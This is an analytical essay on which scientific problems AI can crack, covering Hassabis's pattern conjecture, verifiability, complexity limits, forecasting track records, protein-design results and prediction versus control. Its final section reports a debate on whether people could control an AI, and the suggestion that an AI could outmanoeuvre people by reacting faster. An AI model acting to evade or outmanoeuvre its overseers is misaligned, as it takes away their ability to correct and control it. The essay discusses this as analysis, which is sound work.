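Success rates differ so much between kinds of problem that it would help to know in advance which kind a new problem is. The best-known proposal comes from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold. In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (Hassabis, 2024), he conjectured that a classical learning algorithm (one that runs on ordinary rather than quantum computers) can efficiently discover and model "any pattern that can be generated or found in nature".

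In a 2025 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, Hassabis argued that a network can learn the structure of living things, mountains and planetary orbits because evolution, weathering and similar processes shaped them. What survives such a process is stable and far from random, and the network can use its structure to narrow a search. He expects exceptions, since factoring large numbers may offer no pattern to learn and chaotic systems could be difficult. His main example is proteins. According to the University of Cambridge's *Driving scientific discovery with AI*, he argues that AlphaFold approximates their structures on ordinary computers, even though proteins are quantum systems and might seem to need a quantum simulation.

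His lecture also lists three criteria for a suitable problem: a massive space of possible solutions, a clear objective to optimise, and either plenty of data or an accurate and efficient simulator.

### What the conjecture rules out

The conjecture is hard to test because Hassabis doesn't define "pattern" or "efficiently". If a pattern is anything that a fast program can generate, including the output of ciphers, the conjecture can be true only if secure cryptography is impossible. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, compare five standards of learning. The weakest requires a learner only to do slightly better than guessing on typical functions that small circuits compute, and secure cryptography rules out even that. *Samplability makes learning easier* (2025) cites a 1993 result in the other direction, that if one-way functions don't exist,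 a learner can learn every class of functions on average from efficiently generated data. If a pattern is instead whatever a learner can find, the conjecture is true by definition.

The word "efficiently" is also ambiguous. Hassabis suggests in the interview that a computer could probably model a cellular automaton well enough by running it forward. That may take polynomial time, but it isn't a shortcut, because the computer still has to work through every step.

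According to Quantum Frontiers' *Can AI Predict the Quantum Universe?* (2025), a counterexample to the conjecture would need a measurable signal that a quantum computer can calculate and verify, but that is hard for ordinary computers to calculate at typical settings of the system. Quantum devices can already produce random samples that ordinary computers can't feasibly reproduce, but these don't count because a second run gives a seemingly unrelated list and no experiment could confirm a prediction. Google has demonstrated a candidate signal on a quantum chip, using artificial random circuits. Whether such signals are common in nature is unknown.

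In *Learning with Simulators*, Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues (2026) prove a narrower result about a learner that receives a series of inputs from an unknown process and has to label each one before it gets the correct label. If a polynomial-time program can generate the inputs, and the labels follow a fixed rule from a simple enough class, the learner's share of wrong answers falls towards zero without it having to learn the process itself. But the limit on the number of errors grows exponentially with the length of the shortest program that generates the inputs, and is around 10^15 for a 40-bit program. The theorem also assumes that the rule is simple, when scientists usually want to find out whether it is.

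The three criteria are more concrete, but they come from problems that DeepMind chose and solved. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Hassabis says his team looks for these features when deciding what to work on, so DeepMind's record can't show how often it would have solved problems without them.

The criteria are not sufficient either. Factoring meets all three, because the number of possible factors is enormous, multiplication checks an answer, and a computer can make unlimited examples by multiplying random primes. Ciphers also meet them. A huge search space makes a shortcut valuable, but it isn't evidence that one exists. Learned models forecast the weather well, even though forecasting involves no search through possible solutions.

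### Ease of checking

Another proposal is that AI improves fastest at tasks whose answers are easy to check. Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei lists five properties that make a task verifiable: people agree on what a good answer is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks quality, and answers can be ranked from better to worse. Wei expected AI to solve every solvable problem with these properties within a few years, though the word "solvable" makes that prediction hard to refute. Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, calls verifiability the "most predictive feature" of a task and says a verifiable task is one an AI system can practise, meaning that it can start again, make many attempts and get an automatic score for each.

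Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed. But Wei also notes that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so few of these benchmarks contain hard-to-check tasks for comparison. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that several measures of AI ability began to rise faster around 2024, but warns that progress on harder-to-check tasks may not have sped up as much. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* gave 12 models from a three-year period the same piece of research to reproduce. Progress was steady when measured finely, but the earliest attempts were so poor that an automatic check would have had nothing to grade, so how verifiable a task looks depends partly on the model.

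A quick way to check solutions isn't enough to predict that a shortcut exists. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can check a proposed group by looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a general method much faster than trying every group. Every problem in NP has a quick check by definition. Existing tools solve many practical instances of the hardest NP problems, as the same blog's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) points out, so something other than the check must distinguish those instances from the rest.

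Wei's fifth property does distinguish some of them. When answers are only right or wrong, Wei suggests averaging over many examples to get a graded score. This doesn't work for the ten-bit parity problem, because a guess with nine of the ten positions correct still scores 50 per cent on average.

### Seven features and how to measure them

Each of these features is only useful for prediction if someone can measure it before solving the problem.

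| Feature | Measurement | Favourable result |
|---|---|---|
| Data coverage | Distance from new cases to the nearest training cases, counting near-duplicates once | Small |
| Locality | Accuracy of a simple sum of terms that each depend on a few neighbouring inputs | High |
| Selection by evolution or design | Advantage of one fixed method on real cases over randomised cases of the same size | Large |
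| Sensitivity | How often a small change to one input changes the answer | Rarely |
| Noise | How often repeated measurements of the same case disagree | Rarely |
| Tolerance for approximate answers | Largest error that leaves the user's decision unchanged, compared with a typical error | Large |
| Cheap verifier | Cost of a check compared with the cost of finding an answer, and how often the check is wrong | Low for both |

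Locality needs a strict definition, because ciphers also have the looser property that Poggio (2026) emphasises, which is being composed of pieces with few inputs. Being a sum of local terms is a much stricter requirement, and fitting such a sum takes little computation.

Whether selection leaves patterns that a model can exploit depends on what is selected for. Claude Fable 5.2 predicted the next residue far better in real, evolved proteins than in shuffled ones, which is the kind of difference this measurement is meant to detect. Cryptographers, however, select for ciphers without patterns.

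Sensitivity can also be a poor guide by itself. Flipping one of 101 random bits changes their majority about 8 per cent of the time and always changes their parity, which fits with parity being harder to learn. But the parity of ten bits among 100 is also very hard to learn, and a random flip changes it only 10 per cent of the time, close to the figure for majority. Measuring how well a few inputs predict the answer helps distinguish the two cases. A single bit predicts the majority correctly 54 per cent of the time, but no set of nine bits predicts the ten-bit parity better than guessing.

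Noise limits checking as well as prediction. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that no fixed checking procedure can be perfectly accurate when people genuinely disagree about the right answer.

### Contrasts inside one domain

Comparing proteins with ciphers can't show which feature predicts a shortcut, because they differ in nearly every feature. Pairs of problems from the same domain are more informative.

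For proteins, the main difference is the depth of the alignment. *Protriever* (2025) groups 217 experiments on the effects of mutations by this depth, defined as the effective number of different sequences divided by the length of the protein. EVE, a model that accounts for how positions vary together, ranked the mutations with a correlation of 0.42 with the experiments when the depth was below 1, and 0.48 when it was above 100. A model that treats each position separately scored 0.43 and 0.32 in the same groups. Modelling the links between positions therefore didn't help with shallow alignments but helped a great deal with deep ones, though the groups contain different proteins.

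The evidence on protein structures is less clear. *Lightweight MSA Design Advances Protein Folding From Evolutionary Embeddings* (2025) describes accuracy as highly correlated with the quality and depth of the alignment. But the number of sequences can be a poor guide to accuracy. *One Mistake, Three Layers* (2026) cites a report that a few distant relatives can restore AlphaFold 3's accuracy where many near-identical sequences can't. In its own test on 534 proteins, the number of sequences had almost no correlation (0.05) with how well the internal representations of Boltz-1, a similar network, reveal the position of a protein's pockets. That test didn't measure how accurately Boltz-1 predicts structures. In *Auto-Research Agent on MSA Organization to Improve Protein-Protein Complex Structure Prediction* (2026), an AI agent that chose sequences for each target improved AlphaFold 3's predictions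 of complexes while using alignments about 60 per cent shallower. Coverage probably predicts success better when near-duplicates aren't counted.

Hassabis's criteria rate chess and Nim equally, because both have a clear objective, exact rules and unlimited practice games. Yet networks trained by self-play master chess but fail at Nim with several heaps. Sensitivity and locality both predict this, since counting pieces gives a useful estimate of who is winning at chess, while an estimate that leaves out even one heap can be useless in Nim. Easy verification predicts the opposite, because the nim-sum immediately confirms a winning move in Nim and chess has no comparable check. Nim also has a very short exact solution, so the features here predict whether a fitted network will find a shortcut rather than whether one exists.

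In weather, learned models predict large scales well without tracking small ones. The toy atmosphere is the best test of this, because its networks could be given complete data on both. Errors in the slow variables grew far more slowly in the network that never received the fast ones. Sensitivity therefore predicts the shortcut, but only after someone has chosen which variables to keep. Locality doesn't predict it, since gusts depend on their surroundings at least as much as large weather systems do.

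Several features could explain why crystal energies are easier to predict than synthesis. Energy is nearly a sum of local terms, density functional theory (DFT) supplies millions of examples, and researchers can check a prediction by calculation. Synthesis has none of these advantages, and chemists may dispute even the result of a laboratory check. Because the two problems differ in all of these features at once, we can't tell from comparing them which feature matters most.

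Industrial and random logic formulas have the same format and the same quick check for a proposed solution. Solvers do far better on the industrial ones, unless the random formulas are well away from the satisfiability threshold. The obvious difference is that industrial formulas describe things people designed. Data coverage would favor random formulas, because a computer can generate unlimited numbers of them, while industrial ones are limited. But design isn't necessary for a shortcut, because random formulas far below the threshold are easy too.

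The next table shows whether each feature favours the easier member of each pair. "No difference" means the feature is about the same for both, so it can't explain why the results differ.

| Feature | Deep vs shallow alignments | Chess vs Nim | Large vs small weather scales | Crystal energy vs synthesis | Industrial vs random formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data coverage | Right | No difference | No difference | Right | Wrong |
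| Locality | No difference | Right | No difference | Right | Unclear |
| Selection | No difference | No difference | No difference | No difference | Right |
| Sensitivity | No difference | Right | Right | Unclear | Unclear |
| Noise | No difference | No difference | No difference | Right | No difference |
| Tolerance | No difference | Right | No difference | Unclear | No difference |
| Cheap verifier | No difference | Wrong | No difference | Right | No difference |

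No feature predicts the result correctly in more than two of the five contrasts. Sensitivity and locality look best, since each is right twice and never wrong, but five contrasts are too few to rank the features with confidence. The marks are also judgements about cases whose results were already known, and Hassabis's criteria have the same weakness. Only one contrast tests selection, because in the others both members are evolved, both are designed, or neither is evolved or designed.

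### Fitted models and models that reason

Most of these contrasts involve models fitted to examples, which need training data similar to the cases they will face. A model that reasons and checks its work sometimes doesn't need such data. Gradient descent fails on parity, but a language model that proposed and tested short programs often found the rule. The serious attack on HAWK, a lattice scheme, came from a reasoning model, not a fitted network. High sensitivity is much less of an obstacle to a method that can use algebra.

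*Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) similarly describes predictive models such as AlphaFold as limited by data coverage, and search programs such as FunSearch as dependent on a reliable objective. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) tested language models on checking their own and other models' answers. Checking helped more on mathematics, logic formulas and Sudoku than on factual recall, where confirming an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it.

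Having a verifier doesn't predict which problems a reasoning model will solve. OpenAI's model fully solved only about 6 per cent of the open mathematical problems it attempted. A proof of almost any of the others could also have been checked in Lean, so having a check can't explain why the model solved some problems and not others. Reasoning models also depend on data, because they learned their techniques from a very large body of written mathematics and code.

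### Scoring an unsolved problem

Hassabis hopes eventually to simulate a whole cell accurately enough to replace many laboratory experiments. Part of that problem is predicting which pairs of genes interact. No deep-learning model in the 2025 comparison of gene perturbation models beat the no-change baseline at this task.

Four features of the gene-interaction problem make a shortcut less likely. The training data were sparse, covering 62 of about 200 million possible gene pairs, or one in three million. The problem lacks locality, because an interaction is by definition what a sum of single-gene effects leaves out. Many interactions are too small to measure reliably above the noise. Checking a prediction requires a laboratory experiment.

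Two of these features are favourable, and sensitivity is unknown. Evolution has organised genes into pathways, so related pairs may interact in similar ways. Biologists could also use very imperfect answers. Only about 4 per cent of the measurements in that comparison differed clearly from the sum, so a shortlist that was right 20 per cent of the time would be five times as good as choosing at random.

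Nobody has worked out how much weight each feature deserves, so four against two is only a rough score. It suggests that models fitted to a few hundred pairs or fewer will not consistently beat the no-change baseline at finding interactions. A reasoning model might do better by using published research on biological pathways, but it would have no easy way to test its hypotheses.

A blind contest could prove this wrong. If a model fitted to so few pairs clearly beat the baseline on new pairs in several cell types, the score would have given too little weight to evolved structure. If models still failed after training on 100,000 well-chosen pairs, the prediction about small data sets would still hold, but a shortage of data would be a poor explanation for the failures, and noise a more likely one.

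## What the record implies for forecasting AI capabilities

A problem's features give a forecaster only rough guidance. Some writers think complexity theory offers firmer guidance, because a hardness theorem applies to every machine, including those not yet built. If they are right, a forecaster can know some limits on AI in advance.

### The case that hardness limits AI

Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research laboratory, argued in Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2025) that intractable problems would limit a superintelligent AI, as they limit people. Nobody can prove theorems about intelligence, because the word has no technical definition, but hardness has a precise one. Complexity theorists classify problems by the best possible method of solving them on any machine that works like known computers, so the classification holds however clever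 the solver is. Adams also suggests building safeguards out of intractable problems, as cryptographers do.

The writer Ramez Naam applies similar reasoning to AI systems that design their successors. In a passage quoted in Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Naam supposes that creating a mind of intelligence N takes effort proportional to N². An AI twice as intelligent as its makers could then design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. This figure is too pessimistic even under his own assumptions, because the makers had already built something more intelligent than themselves. A reader of Naam's blog redid the calculation, assuming that a mind of intelligence 1 can build one of intelligence 2. Successive designs then reach 2.8, 3.4 and 3.7, and approach a ceiling of 4.

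Chaos sets a limit on prediction that more computing power can't remove. Jeffrey Heninger, then at the research group AI Impacts, used pinball to make this point in 2023. Suppose each bounce off a round bumper multiplies any error in the ball's predicted position by five. An error the width of an atom, about 10^-10 metres, grows to a centimetre within 12 bounces. Measuring the ball a thousand times more precisely would extend any forecast by only about four bounces.

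### Worst cases, exact answers and constant factors

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer, replies that the argument from complexity depends on a chain of premises. It requires that most important tasks be hard in the technical sense, so that anyone can solve only small cases of them. The best agent would then solve only slightly larger cases than its rivals, gain only slightly more from doing so, and have little long-term effect. Gwern considers each step questionable or false.

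The first step is mistaken because the worst case is not the usual one. Adams's examples of hard problems are the travelling salesman, satisfiability and packing a bag with the most valuable items it can carry, and people routinely solve large cases of all three. With 1,000 items, there are about 10^301 ways to pack the bag. But if the weights are whole numbers and the bag holds 10,000 units, a program can find the best selection in about ten million steps by storing the best result for each smaller capacity. The packing problem becomes hard only when the weights are enormous numbers that have to fit exactly.

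A better method can help even if it still takes exponential time. If a method takes 2^n steps, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only ten more variables, which supports Naam's argument. But with a budget of 2^40 steps, a method that takes 1.3^n steps can handle 105 variables, compared with 40 for the 2^n method. Naam's ceiling also assumes a fixed supply of computing power. If effort is intelligence multiplied by computing power, and computing power doubles with each generation, the ceiling disappears.

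Small advantages can also bring large rewards. A chess program, for example, can win consistently without coming close to solving the game. Gwern quotes Scott Aaronson's observation that robots would only need better rules of thumb than people have to defeat humanity, and wouldn't need to solve arbitrary NP problems.

The complexity argument has a poor record on its own examples. Naam cited protein folding as a case of exponential difficulty, but AlphaFold later predicted most single-chain structures without solving the general problem. The argument from chaos holds for exact states, but many questions can be answered without them. Weather models didn't need 10^30 years of records, and the owner of a pinball machine can predict its average score without tracking any ball.

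### Problems that are hard in practice as well

*10 quick takes about AGI* goes further than Gwern and claims that complexity theory does not matter in practice for the limits of AI or human ability, because a solver can exploit a pattern in the particular case, accept an approximate answer, or avoid the problem.

In a 2016 online exchange with gwern, lazygraduatestudent, who studies complexity theory, accepted the usual caveats about worst cases and constant factors but pointed out that many problems are hard both in theory and in practice. One example is working out who would win a game of Go, and by how much, from a randomly chosen position. This problem almost certainly has no efficient solution, and a computer the size of the galaxy might not be enough to solve it. Solvers have also failed on random formulas near the threshold, as has every published attack on full-strength Speck. In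 these cases the theory is backed by years of failed attempts on the instances that matter, which is much better evidence of difficulty than NP-hardness alone.

An AI that can't do a computation may still reach the goal behind it another way. lazygraduatestudent imagines two people who write to each other on devices that can only edit and encrypt text. An eavesdropper would have to break the encryption or get hold of a device. Gwern answers that spies usually target the devices, by hacking computers, planting hardware or picking up stray signals. In the comments on *10 quick takes about AGI*, the writer expects some ciphers to withstand even a superintelligence but doubts that this would protect anyone.

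Forecasts should therefore separate breaking a cipher from reading messages encrypted with it. It is fairly safe to predict that no AI will recover a random key of a long-studied cipher from encrypted messages alone by 2030, but much less safe to predict that none will read a particular company's encrypted messages. The first prediction is also less safe for young schemes, as the attack on HAWK showed. Adams's proposed safeguards would therefore need to use old, heavily attacked problems and have secure equipment around them.

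### What past forecasts got wrong

Forecasters who didn't use complexity theory also expected too little progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. Superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events) and the general public were furthest off. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

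| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
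| AI solves an open problem of Millennium Prize difficulty | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd made the FrontierMath forecast in August 2025, along with a forecast of 97 per cent for the end of 2030. The forecast started too low and rose too slowly, and converting scores to odds (94 per cent is 94 to 6) separates these two errors. The forecast odds rise by a factor of about 2.9 a year between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. The real score was already 40 per cent at the end of 2025, and at Todd's pace it would have reached about 60 per cent by September 2026. Starting too low therefore accounts for less than half of the miss. The rest came from underestimating the pace, since the actual odds rose more than twentyfold in those nine months.

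Misjudged investment probably explains little of the error in forecasts of AI's progress in mathematics. The superforecasters' revenue forecast was only modestly low, while the researchers' date for a major mathematical result was 28 years late. Todd's mathematics forecasts were far too low, but his median forecast for the leading AI companies' revenue, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may prove too high. Revenue is an imperfect stand-in for computing power, but if he overestimated revenue, he must have misjudged something else to underestimate progress in mathematics.

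Todd gives several reasons. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a forecast between the fast trend and the slow one. He also read benchmark scores on the wrong scale, treating a rise from 2 to 4 per cent as smaller than it was. Besides these errors about pace, he made one about the structure of mathematics, expecting a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. He gave AI only a 7 per cent chance of solving a major open problem by December 2027.

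Structure and computing power are hard to separate completely. Checking one lemma at a time makes a proof search feasible, but the search may still need thousands of agents, as the Navier–Stokes result did. A forecaster in 2024 who fully understood the structure could still have been wrong about when anyone would pay for such a search.

Short-range forecasts have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7. The same forecasters were too low by about 13 percentage points on a test of simple computer tasks and by 20 on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. Their success on FrontierMath shows that the available information was enough to make a better forecast than Todd's, which was much lower.

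Correcting every forecast upwards by the same amount would be a mistake. Most of the large misses were on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Most forecasters were right that AI would not have large effects on GDP or employment by now, and the deep-learning models of gene perturbation did worse than their builders had hoped.

### From specialised models to general-purpose ones

Most of the successes in proteins, weather and games came from models built for one task. If general-purpose models pick up these abilities easily, forecasters can expect each narrow success to spread quickly. Protein design is a good test of whether they do, because specialised programs already do it well.

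A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), describes the laboratory work behind OpenAI's November 2026 announcement. GPT-6.2 used only reasoning and ordinary code to design the shapes of small proteins meant to bind to five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9 per cent) bound to their targets. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, reported 19 per cent.

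Those two rates come from different experiments, and success depends heavily on the target. A Japanese summary, oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), reports between one and 18 successes per target. If OpenAI tested about the same number of designs against each target, the success rate ranged from less than 2 per cent to 28 per cent. A different set of targets could easily close the gap with RFdiffusion or double it.

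OpenAI's models did better at changing proteins that already worked. When they redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibodies), 70 per cent of the 182 new sequences bound. On MotifBench, a computer test of building a protein around a fixed fragment, an unreleased model succeeded 43.7 per cent of the time and RFdiffusion 27.8 per cent, with GPT-6.2 slightly below RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 also reportedly placed small molecules correctly in 93 per cent of cases, against 50 per cent for the specialised program DiffDock-L. These results are respectable, but the baselines are weak, since protein designers now have newer versions of RFdiffusion. OpenAI acknowledges that its models predict whole structures poorly and may have memorised parts of some tests.

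Anthropic had reported higher success rates in August, with a different method. *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* reports that Claude designed successful binders against 14 of 15 targets, and that between 22 and 35 per cent of its designs bound. But Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, points out that Claude did this by running specialised programs, including a newer RFdiffusion. It followed a prompt of about 30,000 tokens on how to conduct such a project, and the run against many targets used 12,500 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. Claude's ability to manage the specialists' tools makes protein design available to more people but doesn't replace the tools.

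A general-purpose model can also learn from the specialists' data. In Tu's test of next-residue prediction, the gap in accuracy between real and shuffled proteins was 10 percentage points for Claude Opus 5, 27 for Opus 5.5 and 45 for Fable 5.2, which beat every open protein language model in the comparison. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 could also predict residues in proteins first made public in August 2026, after the models' training ended, so they hadn't simply memorised the answers. GPT-6.2 showed no such ability. OpenAI's design results therefore probably depended little on large-scale training on sequences, though Tu's test can't measure what the models learned from published structures.

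Forecasters can expect a general-purpose model to use a specialised program almost as soon as one exists. Training on specialist data can produce a sudden jump in ability from one version to the next, and outsiders may not learn of it until someone tests for it. There is less evidence that general-purpose models can find regularities in biology that specialised models have missed. Ouyang monitored Claude Mythos 5.1's reasoning as it folded proteins and concluded that the model was recalling structures.

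### Forecasting existence and timing separately

"Will AI learn to plan chemical synthesis?" is too vague to forecast, because the answer depends on which compounds count and what the AI has to beat. For a better question, suppose outside chemists pick 100 oxides that nobody has made, all with energies fairly close to the convex hull. By the end of 2028, will an AI system that chooses one recipe for each oxide succeed clearly more often than experienced chemists with the same equipment?

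The baseline here is strong because chemists know a great deal about which ingredients react, and they can already use a simple score that compares a target with its competitors. The data include few failures, though a robotic laboratory could record them. Verification is slow, since a single attempt can take days, and experts sometimes disagree about what came out of the furnace, as the argument over A-Lab showed.

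The forecaster can then ask whether a shortcut exists before asking when anyone will find it. These probabilities are judgements, and another forecaster could reasonably choose different ones.

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| A regularity exists that would let an AI clearly beat the chemists | 80% |
| Someone compiles a large record of failed syntheses by the end of 2027 | 50% |
| An AI beats the chemists by the end of 2028, given the regularity and the record | 50% |
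| The same, given the regularity but no record | 15% |
| Someone runs and publishes a fair test in time, given such an AI | 60% |

The first figure is high because a simple score already fits most successful recipes, which suggests there is more to learn. It is well below 100 per cent because impurities and the movement of atoms through a solid may matter in ways no practical data set records. It shouldn't be as low as the 21 to 39 per cent of learned fluid solvers that beat a strong baseline, because that range is a rate per attempt, not per problem. The timing figures are lower than Todd's results might suggest, since an AI can't practise synthesis as fast as mathematics.

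If the regularity exists, the chance of success by the deadline is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15, or about 33 per cent. Multiplying by 0.8 gives 26 per cent for the ability itself, and multiplying again by 0.6 gives 16 per cent for a published demonstration. A forecaster who reported only the 16 per cent would seem to doubt that AI can do this at all, when most of the doubt is about whether it will happen by the deadline and be tested.

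The calculation also shows that learning whether the record of failures will exist is more useful than refining the probability that the regularity exists. Raising the probability of the regularity from 60 to 90 per cent raises the chance of the ability only from 20 to 29 per cent, whereas that chance is 12 per cent without the record and 40 per cent with it. Failure by a deadline is weak evidence of impossibility, which is easy to forget when one number covers both whether something is possible and whether it will happen in time. If the record appears and AI still loses to the chemists in 2028, the probability that the regularity exists should fall only from 80 per cent to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2), or 67 per cent.

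### Prediction without control

An accurate forecast doesn't by itself let anyone change the outcome. A model trained on hospital records might learn that patients on oxygen are more likely to die. This predicts well because doctors give oxygen to the sickest patients, but withholding oxygen would kill people. To choose an action, a planner needs to know what it would cause, and data on what usually happens may not include that information.

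This problem already arises with AI systems that forecast events. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that these systems equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election, but that conditional questions, such as how a particular winner would affect the chance of a stock market crash, remain a challenge. Even on ordinary questions, it is unclear whether the systems are ahead. Wilson (2026) found in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals and a team of the ten best bots practically tied, though four of the professionals beat every individual bot. The tie could mean that both teams are near the limit of what anyone can foresee, or that both lack the same information.

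Control is also sometimes possible where long-range prediction isn't. Gwern cites John von Neumann's hope that people would predict stable processes and control unstable ones. A pinball player can't foresee the twelfth bounce but can watch the ball and hit it with a flipper. If the player measures the ball's position to within a millimetre at every bounce and corrects its path each time, the error never grows much beyond five millimetres. This requires quick measurements and reactions, and a flipper strong enough to move the ball.

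Tiny adjustments steered GraphCast's forecasts for weeks, but nobody could tell how to steer real weather with pushes that small, because they would be lost among measurement errors. Waiting until a storm's path is clear removes much of that uncertainty, but by then changing the path takes far more energy.

People are even harder to predict, because they react to what a planner does. lazygraduatestudent suspects that no AI could accurately predict how the world would respond to its political moves. Gwern replies that if an AI can't control a chaotic system, people can hardly use that system to control the AI. Both can be right. Unpredictability limits how far ahead anyone can plan, but an AI might not need a long-range forecast to outmanoeuvre people if it notices changes sooner and responds faster than they do.
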